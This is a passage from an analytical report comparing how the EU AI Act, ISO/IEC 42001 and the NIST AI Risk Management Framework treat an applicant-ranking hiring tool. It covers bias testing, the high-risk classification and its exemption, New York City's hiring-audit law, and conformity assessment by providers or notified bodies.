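NIST describes its framework as "intended to be voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". The framework's first part explains how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy. The second part, the Core, contains four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory describes one outcome. Govern has 19 subcategories, Map 18, Measure 22 and Manage 13.

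Govern covers the whole organisation, while the other functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life. Its outcomes include understanding the organisation's legal duties, keeping an inventory of its AI systems, training staff and making senior leaders responsible for decisions about risk. They also include having ways to collect feedback from people outside the team that built a system, and a procedure for retiring systems safely. These outcomes overlap heavily with the management clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

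Map means understanding a system before measuring it. The maker of the ranking tool would write down what the tool is for, who will use it, what it can't do and what the company has assumed. One assumption might be that past hiring decisions are a fair guide to who would do a job well. The company would then estimate how likely and how large each effect would be, good or bad, based on past uses of similar tools, public incident reports and outside feedback.

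Under Measure, the company chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and tests the tool in conditions similar to those in which employers will use it. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the tool, or both, so colleagues from another department are enough. The company should also document any risk that it will not or cannot measure. This resembles the ISO rule on leaving out controls, but NIST doesn't require a reason.

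Several outcomes under Measure contain the phrase "as identified in the MAP function", so they depend on how well the company did that earlier work. If the company did not think of older applicants when it mapped the tool's effects, it could complete every measurement it had planned without comparing applicants by age.

In the Manage function, the company uses the measurements to decide whether the tool achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it. It ranks the risks, chooses to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and documents the remaining risks for buyers and users. It also considers "viable non-AI alternative systems", a step that neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 states as directly. For a small employer with thirty applicants per vacancy, a standard application form and an hour of a recruiter's time might work as well as the tool. After release, the company monitors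 the tool and needs a way to switch it off if it doesn't work as intended.

### Characteristics, profiles and the Playbook

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. For the ranking tool, validity means that a high score indicates suitability for the job. Explainability concerns how the tool arrived at a score, and interpretability concerns what the score means to the recruiter.

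The characteristics can conflict. To find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, which intrudes on their privacy. A simpler model may be easier to explain but predict job performance less well. NIST acknowledges these trade-offs and leaves organisations to settle them based on the setting and the law. It doesn't set a minimum for any of the seven characteristics, so a company could give up some fairness for accuracy and still describe its decision in the framework's terms.

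A *profile* adapts the framework to a particular use, sector or organisation. A company can write a current profile of what it does now and a target profile of what it wants to do, then plan how to close the gap. For example, the current profile for the ranking tool might say that its maker compares results for men and women once a year, and the target profile might add comparisons by age and disability and require all of them before every release. NIST also writes profiles for others to use. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

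The *Playbook* is a companion to the Core. For each subcategory, it offers suggested actions, documentation questions, and further reading. NIST presents the suggestions as material to borrow from, not as a checklist. The *Playbook* contains most of the detail that a developer would find lacking in the Core's 72 short outcomes, but a company can skip it and still say that it uses the framework.

### Where the revision stands in December 2026

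The 2023 text is still the current version of the framework. The federal executive order that had promoted it was withdrawn in January 2025, but the framework remained in place because, as Dhiman explains, it was voluntary guidance in its own right. NIST states on its website that "a revised version is in progress", but it appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026.

A change of vocabulary made this harder to follow. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies are now to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing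 regulations, contracts or historical documents.

NIST adopted the new term quickly but did not rename the framework. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its topic page on AI, had its present title by 30 September 2026 but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against "SI systems" and how to defend against them, with comments open until 18 December. The report does not revise the framework. When NIST publishes a new version of the framework, it may well have "SI" in the title, since it will be a new document. A company that refers to the framework in a contract would be wise to give the version number.

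The revision could affect the substance too. The White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion clearly affects two subcategories. One recommends that a team with a "diversity of demographics" inform decisions about risk, and the other recommends demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. The effect of the instruction on climate change is less clear, because the subcategory on environmental impact doesn't mention climate. The subcategory on bias refers only to "fairness and bias", so NIST could follow the diversity instruction literally without changing it. But NIST's longer explanation of fairness does mention equity, and officials might read the instruction broadly. For now, a company using the framework should still test for bias, and discrimination law applies whatever NIST writes.

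### Testing the ranking tool for bias

All three documents call for the tool's maker to look for bias, but they describe the task differently and require different records.

| | AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker should do | Examine the data for bias, take measures against it and test the system | Assess effects on individuals, groups and society; set checks for data quality and for the system | Evaluate fairness and bias, as identified under Map |
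| Pass mark | None; the maker sets a threshold before testing | None; the maker sets its own criteria | None; the maker sets its own tolerance |
| Record | Technical documentation, available to authorities for ten years | Results of the assessments, kept for a period the maker sets, and the statement of applicability | Documented results, with no set form or period |

Of the three, the AI Act comes closest to describing a test for bias. Article 10 requires the provider to examine the data, and Article 9 requires it to test the finished system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause or control with "bias" or "fairness" in its title. The subject comes up in the guidance on impact assessment and on data quality, which a company has to combine itself. The NIST framework has a subcategory for bias, Measure 2.11, but it is only one sentence long.

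The Playbook fills in much of what that sentence leaves out. It suggests that an organisation identify the kinds of harm and the groups that could suffer them, including people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women. It also suggests measuring the differences between groups, deciding how large a difference to accept, and planning what to do if the results exceed that limit. This is more helpful on method than anything in the AI Act's articles, but companies are not required to use the Playbook.

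The result can depend on the choice of metric. In the earlier example, the tool shortlisted 20% of men and 14% of women, so it failed the company's 80% test. That test compares selection rates, and statisticians call equal rates *demographic parity*.

Now suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, that experienced recruiters consider 250 of the men and 175 of the women well qualified, and that the tool shortlists 150 of those men and 105 of those women. A well-qualified applicant of either sex has a 60% chance of being shortlisted, so the same tool gets a perfect result on this measure, which is called *equal opportunity*. But the result depends on the recruiters' judgement. If they habitually underrate women, more than 175 of the women were well qualified, and the test left some of them out.

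The Playbook mentions both metrics as possibilities. The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 name neither, and none of the three documents resolves the conflict between the two metrics. A company that wanted a favourable result could choose equal opportunity and accurately report that its tool had passed. Under the AI Act, it would have to make that choice before the test and explain it in a file that an authority can read, so a choice it couldn't defend would be riskier.

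Testing also needs data about applicants, some of it sensitive. Article 4a of the AI Act gives a provider a legal basis for using such data. NIST and ISO can recommend a comparison by ethnic origin or disability, but neither can authorise a company to collect the data for it. In Germany, a company that follows only the voluntary documents still needs a legal basis for collecting that data.

Companies that use several frameworks often rely on a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the items of one to those of another. NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 matches Measure 2.11 to two items of guidance, one on assessing effects on individuals and groups and the other on assessing effects on society. The entry for Measure 2.11 doesn't include the guidance on data quality or on checking that a system works as intended, although a company would probably do the actual testing under those headings. A company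 that relied on the table alone might therefore write a thoughtful impact assessment without ever calculating a selection rate.

NIST also based the crosswalk on the final draft of the ISO standard, not the published version, and it contains some errors, such as one subcategory that appears twice with different matches. It is useful for finding related passages but can't show that meeting one item satisfies another. Dhiman likewise considers crosswalks in general incomplete and in places misleading, because they treat a law, a certifiable standard and voluntary guidance as near substitutes.

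He proposes instead that an organisation use a single set of controls and evidence for all three documents while keeping track of what each one requires. For bias testing this seems practical. The ranking tool's maker could run one test and put the report in its technical documentation, its ISO records and its NIST profile. It would have to design the test around the AI Act, fixing the metric and threshold beforehand, because it can't add that step after seeing the results.

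## Who decides whether the rules apply and how much risk is acceptable

Before a company tests a hiring tool for bias, someone has to decide whether the rules cover the tool and how much bias is acceptable. EU lawmakers made part of the first decision by listing high-risk uses in the AI Act, but each provider still makes the initial judgment about whether its system is on the list and whether an exemption applies. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave both decisions largely to the company.

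### From the Annex III list to a classification

A provider classifies its system by comparing the system's *intended purpose* with the uses listed in Annex III. A use that isn't listed can't be high-risk under the annex, however much harm it does. The Commission can add a use through a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation. Under the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the new use must fall within the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether people can realistically opt out and how easily the outcome could be reversed. In recruitment, for example, an applicant can rarely refuse an employer's ranking tool or undo a rejection.

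The provider defines a system's intended purpose, but the Act takes account of sales material, instructions and technical documentation as well as any disclaimer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. For example, if a company's contract forbids using its general office assistant for recruitment, but a video on its website shows a manager using it to pick the best five CVs, the Commission would treat the assistant as a high-risk system.

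Human involvement doesn't take a system off the list either. The European Commission considers only the intended purpose at this stage, so a recruiter's power to overrule a ranking makes no difference. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't cite that oversight as grounds for exemption.

These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the Commission's lateness helped speed the Digital Omnibus through. The Commission later extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's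 *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* mentions no formal timetable, but it probably predates the extension because it gives the original June deadline. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

### The exemption for listed systems

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below follow the Commission's draft, but those for completed human work apply its general examples to hiring.

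| Condition | A hiring tool that could qualify | A hiring tool that could not |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Confirms with an official register that an applicant is a qualified lawyer | Labels applications "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Finds contradictions in a recruiter's finished report | Replaces the recruiter's shortlist with a substantially different one |
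| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Checks anonymised records of past hiring for bias | Also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | Scores each CV against the vacancy |

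The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For instance, "improving" a recruiter's work means refining it without changing anyone's rights or legal or economic position. But the condition on patterns lets a tool compare a finished decision with earlier ones and point out a discrepancy, and a recruiter may then change the decision after a meaningful review of the evidence.

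The provider doesn't have to measure any risk to use the exemption, even though the exemption refers to "significant risk". The Commission reads it as requiring no separate assessment of risk besides the four conditions. A system that meets one of them can qualify even if some risk remains, but ten years of data showing no harm wouldn't exempt a system that meets none. Providers therefore have less room to manipulate a risk score, since they have to argue about what the system does.

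That can still be hard to settle. The Commission would exempt a tool that organises incoming CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but not one that searches CV databases and the internet for people who meet a recruiter's criteria and then produces a shortlist. It is less clear what happens when a recruiter searches the exempt database for "nurse, five years' experience" and gets 12 names. The answer depends largely on whether the software merely retrieves records or selects candidates, and a small change to the search function could move it from one category to the other. The draft is also inconsistent, as it calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks.

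### Why the ranking tool does not qualify

The maker of the applicant-ranking tool can't claim the exemption. The tool's scores are evaluations, so it does more than a narrow procedural or preparatory task. It also ranks applicants before a recruiter has assessed them, so it can't meet the two conditions that require a completed human activity or assessment. In the Commission's example of such a tool, the rankings are "a primary input for decision-making" even though recruiters retain discretion.

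A more decisive obstacle is that, under Article 6(3), a listed system is always high-risk if it performs *profiling* of people. The Act takes this term from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. The ranking tool uses an applicant's CV to estimate how well they suit the job, which is profiling on any ordinary reading. This rule is in the Act itself, so the result would stand even if the Commission rewrote its guidelines.

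Splitting the tool into a module that reads CVs and another that scores them wouldn't exempt it, because the European Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system. Replacing the numbers with "high fit" and "low fit" wouldn't help either, because the tool would still evaluate applicants. The company could remove the scoring and sell software that copies degrees, languages and dates of employment into a standard table. That product would probably qualify for the exemption, but employers would no longer be buying a ranking tool.

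### What an exempt provider has to record

If a provider uses the exemption, neither it nor its customers have to meet the high-risk requirements. But Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and to register the system in the EU database. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system is on the list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The authorities can ask for the document, but the provider doesn't need their approval.

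The file for the table-making software might need only a few pages. The company would state that the software copies information without judging it, and would have to check that this was true. If the software left out applicants whose CVs it couldn't read, without flagging them, it would be filtering people, and the company's reasoning would fail.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty altogether. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would reduce accountability and encourage providers to misuse the exemption. Lawmakers kept the duty but deleted points 7 and 9 from the list of required information in Annex VIII, section B. Providers therefore no longer have to submit a short summary of their grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available. They must still name the condition they rely on and describe the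 system's intended purpose.

In a recital, lawmakers called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but wanted to reduce its cost. The saving looks small, because the provider has to write out its reasons for its own file anyway. The loss may be larger. An official who sees "narrow procedural task" in an entry can no longer read even a short explanation and has to request the file. (How much of the database the public can see is a separate matter.)

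### Risk tolerance and scope in the voluntary documents

NIST asks the organisation to determine and document its own risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and to match its risk management effort to that tolerance (Govern 1.3). It has no list of high-risk uses from which a company would need an exemption. NIST says that risk tolerance can depend on law, industry norms and the organisation's priorities and resources, and may change over time. It also recommends safely stopping development or deployment when a system poses an unacceptable risk, such as when severe harm is already occurring. Apart from such extreme cases, the organisation has to decide what is unacceptable.

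Suppose two companies in Texas test identical ranking tools and find that women's chance of being shortlisted is 85% of men's. One company has set its minimum at 80% and releases its tool, while the other has set it at 90% and goes back to work on the model. Both have followed the framework. NIST allows this because acceptable risk depends on the setting, and a single number would suit neither a hospital nor a video game studio. That is a good argument against one limit for all AI, but a weaker one against a minimum for hiring tools, because applicants bear the risk and have no say in how much of it the company tolerates.

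ISO/IEC 42001 also lets the company set its own limit on acceptable risk, but requires the company to keep to it. An auditor can object if the company accepts a risk above that limit, so a company can reduce objections by setting a higher limit at the start.

The organisation also sets the scope of its management system, which can cover the whole company, one office or one product line. Under clause 4.3, it has to consider the circumstances that affect its AI work and the requirements of interested parties, such as customers and regulators, and document the scope it chooses. If the American company makes the ranking tool, a chatbot and a program that books interviews, it might start with the booking program, which is simple and rarely hurts anyone, and leave the ranking tool outside the system. Clauses 4 to 10 would then apply to the work on the booking program, and the company would choose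 from the 38 controls to address that program's risks.

A company of 40 people may reasonably start with a narrow scope if it can't reorganise everything at once. This becomes a problem when a customer assumes the scope covers more than it does. If German employers have asked for assurance about the ranking tool, the company has to consider that requirement when it sets the scope, which makes leaving the tool out harder to defend. But the standard does not require a company to include its riskiest product.

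### High-risk in law, low-risk by the company's own measure

In the earlier scoring example, better training data brought the tool's risk score below the company's own limit, so the company could accept the remaining risk under ISO/IEC 42001. It could also accept that risk under the NIST framework if the score was within the company's risk tolerance. The tool is still high-risk under the AI Act because the company still sells it to rank applicants and it still profiles them.

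The legal category determines which duties apply, while the provider's own score describes how much risk it thinks is left. A low score can support the provider's judgement under Article 9 of the EU AI Act that the residual risk is acceptable, but the provider must still make that judgement.

A maker can also find a system's risk unacceptable when the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply. The Commission leaves a program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker out of Annex III as long as only the jobseeker uses it and sees the results. Suppose such a program shows women fewer well-paid jobs than equally qualified men. Its maker might rate both likelihood and severity at 4, for a score of 16, and find the risk unacceptable by its own criteria. The high-risk requirements still wouldn't apply, although other laws might.

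Dhiman summarises scholarly criticism of the Act's categories as top-down and static, because they depend on a list rather than on measured probability and severity. The vacancy program shows why this matters. But the people measuring the risk work for the company that wants to sell the product, so their measurements may be unreliable. A list may put some harmless systems in the wrong category, but a provider can't get its system off the list by lowering a score from 3 to 2. For recruitment, the list seems the safer starting point because applicants can't check the company's calculations.

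### The case against self-classification

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no such exemption, and every use listed in Annex III was high-risk. In September 2023, more than 100 civil-society organisations called on lawmakers to restore that approach in a joint statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. The legal scholar Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, makes a broader case. She argues that lobbying by technology companies and member states weakened the Act and left it with too much self-regulation, weak oversight and far-reaching exceptions. Applied to Article 6(3), the argument has four premises:

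1. The provider decides whether its system is exempt.
2. The provider benefits if the answer is yes.
3. The conditions are vague enough to allow a convenient answer.
4. Nobody is likely to notice a wrong answer in time.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. The European Commission writes that the exemption "depends on a self-assessment by the provider". Lawmakers argue that this is only the first decision, because a market surveillance authority can re-examine the classification, require the provider to comply and penalise deliberate evasion.

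The provider has an equally clear interest in the exemption, because it removes the work of meeting Articles 9 to 15. Lawmakers can reasonably object to the proposal to abolish it, though, because a program that schedules interviews could then need the same risk management and technical documentation as one that decides who gets an interview. That would cost money and take up officials' time without protecting applicants much.

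The dispute over how vague the AI Act's high-risk criteria are is harder to settle. The best-known figures come from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. Its *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified 18% of 106 AI systems used in companies as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, compared with the Commission's earlier estimate of 5% to 15% for AI applications in general.

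appliedAI based these figures on a draft of the Act, before lawmakers had settled the four conditions or the Commission had published its examples. The sample wasn't drawn at random from the market, so the percentages can't show how many systems are high-risk today. They do show that people trying to classify systems properly often couldn't tell whether they were high-risk. The final text and the draft guidelines have since resolved many cases, including the ranking tool, but some uncertainty remains, as with the searchable CV database.

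It is up to the authorities to notice a wrong answer. In 2023, Parliament proposed that a provider should notify the national authority if it thought its listed system posed no significant risk, and the authority would have had three months to object. The final Act instead requires the provider to keep a file and make an entry in the database. This spares authorities from answering every notification, which is useful if most exemptions are for routine tasks such as booking interviews. But a mistaken exemption lasts until somebody looks for it, and the Digital Omnibus has made the database entries less informative.

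The criticism is therefore strongest on detection. The profiling rule alone denies the Article 6(3) exemption to most tools that evaluate people, so the article does not let companies choose whether the Act applies to them. For a borderline product, however, the provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no one else is certain to review that decision.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, leaves employers to judge whether it covers them. It applies to automated tools used in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output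 alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can thus conclude that the law doesn't apply. The recruiters' discretion could put the ranking tool outside the law in New York, but it doesn't remove the tool from Annex III in Germany.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant might. They checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The study can't show how many of the others broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs was outside the definition. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no documents can't tell whether the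 employer broke the law or was never subject to it.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios between groups above 0.8, so they would have passed the 80% test from the earlier example, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fairly good, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that they didn't have to publish. The study can't separate these explanations, but the second would be a serious flaw, because audits would be missing where they were most needed.

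A later audit suggests that enforcement was a problem as well as definition. In 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, which shows that what an authority finds can depend heavily on how closely it looks.

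The AI Act improves on the New York law by requiring a provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption to document its reasoning and register, so authorities at least have a list of systems to check. That duty covers only systems that the provider accepts are on the Annex III list. If the maker of a CV tool decides that its product isn't for recruitment, Article 6(4) doesn't require it to write down why or to register the tool. An official who searched the database would find no entry for it and, like the students in New York, wouldn't know whether the company had broken the law.

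## Self-declaration and outside assessment under the AI Act

Once a provider accepts that its system is high-risk, the system must be checked against Articles 9 to 15 before the first sale. The American company checks its applicant-ranking tool itself, through a procedure the AI Act calls *internal control*, and then draws up a declaration in its own name. For some other systems, a notified body carries out the check at the provider's expense.

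Whether an AI system needs an outside assessor depends only loosely on how serious the possible harm is. A tool that helps decide who gets a job interview never needs one under the current rules. A face-recognition system needs one unless its provider has followed official standards in full. AI in a medical device usually gets one, because medical device law already required it.

### Internal control, step by step

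*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* has four points. The first introduces the procedure, and each of the other three sets out a check.

The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. At the company that makes the ranking tool, a compliance manager might check for a written procedure for each item on the article's list. If there is none for reporting serious incidents, the company has to write one before it continues.

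Next, the provider examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. The manager would find in the file that the tool fell short of the company's 80% minimum in the earlier bias test, and would send it back to the engineers. If a retrained version shortlists 17% of women and 20% of men, the ratio is 85% and the tool passes. But the manager also has to assess whether the 80% minimum, which colleagues chose, was appropriate.

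In the last check, the provider verifies that its design and development process and its monitoring after the sale are consistent with the documentation. Suppose that, according to the file, engineers removed employment gaps from the training data, but they missed one of the four data sets. The manager should discover the error during this check, but can do so only by looking beyond the file.

Annex VI doesn't specify how thorough the checks must be. It doesn't require new tests or a separate report, and the person who built the system can also check it. If the engineer who trained a ranking model reviewed its technical documentation alone, the company would still have completed every step in the annex. The NIST framework, though voluntary, is more demanding about who does the checking.

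The company then draws up an *EU declaration of conformity*, a document stating that the system meets the requirements. Under Article 47, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the company must keep the declaration up to date and available to authorities for ten years, and translate it into a language that the authorities in each country of sale can easily understand. By drawing up the declaration, the company assumes responsibility for compliance, even if it hires a consultant to do the checks.

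The company would next add the CE mark. Because a ranking tool is software, the mark would be a digital one that customers can easily reach through the tool's interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number has to follow the mark. A German employer who sees a CE mark without a number can therefore tell that the provider checked its own system.

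Finally, the company or its authorised representative registers the company and the tool in the EU database. Registration is a notification, so the company doesn't have to wait for an official to approve the tool.

A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after the sale. If the company documents in advance how the ranking model will adapt to new hiring records, changes within that plan don't count as substantial. The company writes the plan and is the first to judge whether a change falls within it.

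### What a notified body does

The procedure in *Annex VII* covers the same quality management system and technical documentation, but a notified body, which is an outside assessor, examines them. Suppose a company makes a face-recognition system to find banned football fans in stadium crowds and sells it in a country where this use is legal. The company applies to a notified body and submits its documentation for both parts of the assessment. It must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also tell each other about refusals, so a company that fails can't hide this from the next body it applies to.

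The notified body can examine more than the file. The provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data where the notified body's task requires it. If the stadium system's test photographs show mostly young men, the notified body can require tests on a wider range of faces. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient.

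The notified body then either issues a certificate or explains why it refused. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the notified body can extend them after a reassessment. While a certificate is valid, the provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance. The notified body periodically audits the quality management system and can retest the AI system during these audits.

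These later audits may matter as much as the first examination. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that internal control has no equivalent, since Annex VI requires the provider to assess its quality management system only once. They argue that a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict, because its performance can decline or its bias can grow in use. The organisation's response then matters, and an assessor can only see that over time. All four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which vouches for the competence of assessors, so they have a professional interest in outside assessment, but their comparison of the two annexes is accurate.

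The AI Act does require providers who use internal control to monitor their systems after the sale, but nobody outside the company routinely checks whether they do.

Assessors also need the right skills. Europe's association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, for the work in Annex VII. It chose this over the standard for auditors of management systems because the work includes examining a particular AI system's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues explain that accreditation for management systems alone does not show that an auditor can assess the technology.

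A certificate doesn't relieve the provider of its duties. The stadium system's maker must still sign the declaration and take responsibility for compliance. Jacobs and colleagues add that a completed conformity assessment doesn't protect a company against product liability claims.

### Which procedure applies to which system

Article 43 assigns the procedures by class of system.

| Class of system | Procedure | Example |
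|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Internal control | The applicant-ranking tool |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Face recognition that follows every relevant standard |
| Annex III, point 1, in other cases | A notified body | Face recognition made before such standards exist |
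| Annex I, Section A (products) | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Software that looks for tumours in medical scans |

Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, so the ranking tool's maker must use the internal control procedure. It can also pay an outside laboratory to test the tool, and a cautious German employer might ask it to, but that check would be voluntary and would not replace internal control. No member state can currently designate a notified body for hiring tools. Annex XIV, which the Digital Omnibus added, lists codes that define what a notified body may assess, and its only codes for Annex III systems cover remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

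For biometrics, the procedure depends on *harmonised standards*, the European technical standards that give providers a detailed way to meet the law. *Common specifications* are rules that the Commission can adopt if suitable standards don't arrive. A provider that has applied one or the other in full may check its own system. If neither is available, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must go to a notified body. If the Commission accepts a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the part under restriction. (How these standards come about is a subject of its own.)

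The stadium system therefore needs a notified body if it is launched before the standards are available, but an identical system launched a year after them might not. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that, under the Commission's first draft, outside assessment of biometrics was likely to shrink as standards appeared.

The idea behind the biometric rule is reasonable: a provider with a detailed standard has less to decide for itself, so its decisions need less outside review. But the Act doesn't apply this idea to the other uses in Annex III. If there is no standard for measuring bias in recruitment, the ranking tool's maker has to interpret words such as "appropriate" and then check its own interpretation, while the maker of the stadium system, also lacking a standard, would have to convince an outsider. Lawmakers may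 have had good reasons to treat biometrics differently, but uncertainty about the requirements affects both companies, so it doesn't justify the difference.

A provider that needs an Annex VII assessment can normally choose any notified body. If the system is intended for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority carries out the assessment instead. If the stadium system's maker offered a version to the police, it couldn't choose its assessor, but it could still use internal control if it had applied the standards in full.

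Article 46 also lets a market surveillance authority authorise a system for a limited period before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. In an urgent case, the police can start using the system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard the results. The ranking tool would be very unlikely to qualify, even if a hospital had many vacancies.

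### AI in products that already have their own rules

Under Article 43(3), a provider of software that looks for tumours in scans follows the procedure in medical device law, and its assessor also examines whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements. The same applies if a product is on both lists. For example, a medical device that infers patients' emotions from their faces would follow the medical procedure rather than the one for biometrics.

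The Digital Omnibus changed what an assessor must examine. Jacobs and colleagues criticised the original Act because some product laws let an assessor examine the AI system without examining the provider's quality management system. They also warned that the Commission's proposal would replace this gap with the opposite one, because it required an assessment of the quality management system but dropped the passages on examining and testing the AI system. The final law closes both gaps by requiring both assessments, and it also includes the periodic audits from Annex VII.

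The same article now states that high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to get a third-party assessment. This seems at first to conflict with Article 6(1), under which AI in a product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires such an assessment.

Some product laws require an outside assessment but waive it for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards. Suppose the law on toys offers such a waiver, and a company makes a robot toy with an AI component that stops the motor when a child's finger gets near a joint. The company may use the waiver only if it has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If it has followed the toy standards but no AI standards, it needs an assessment by a notified body.

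This settles a question that Jacobs and colleagues had raised about the original Act. On a strict reading, a product that could avoid outside assessment did not "require" it, so its AI was not high-risk. They argued for a broader reading, under which the AI is high-risk but the waiver remains available. A recital in the amending law now adopts that reading. The toy company therefore has to meet the AI Act's requirements even if no outsider checks that it does. However, the passages that Article 43(3) borrows from Annex VII describe the work of a notified body, and the article doesn't specify how they apply when there isn't one.

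A more serious gap is that Article 6(1) doesn't classify a product's AI as high-risk if the product needs no outside assessment. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, including some in its highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where an error could kill a patient. This software doesn't have to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, including those on risk management, data and human oversight, although a ranking tool for nurses at the same hospital would. Medical device law has other safeguards, but they weren't written with AI in mind.

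### The AI Office's role before a sale

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, a role in assessment before sale. Article 75(1e) makes it responsible for the conformity assessments of certain high-risk systems under its supervision that need a third-party assessment. The Office supervises systems based on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider or corporate group, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

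In practice this covers mostly biometric systems, because the other Annex III uses go through internal control and the first group excludes AI related to Annex I products. For example, a company might train its own large AI model and use it to build a system that infers callers' emotions from their voices. If no harmonised standards were available, the company would apply to the Commission for an assessment.

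The Commission would then entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The company doesn't simply pick an assessor and negotiate a contract, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the notified body does poor work. This makes the arrangement somewhat more independent than the ordinary one, although the company under assessment still pays the notified body directly.

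If the maker of the ranking tool had also trained the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the maker instead of a national authority, but the maker would still check its own tool before the first sale.

### How many notified bodies there are

According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and keep it up to date. It is unclear how many bodies member states had designated under the AI Act by early December 2026, but the known delays suggest a small number.

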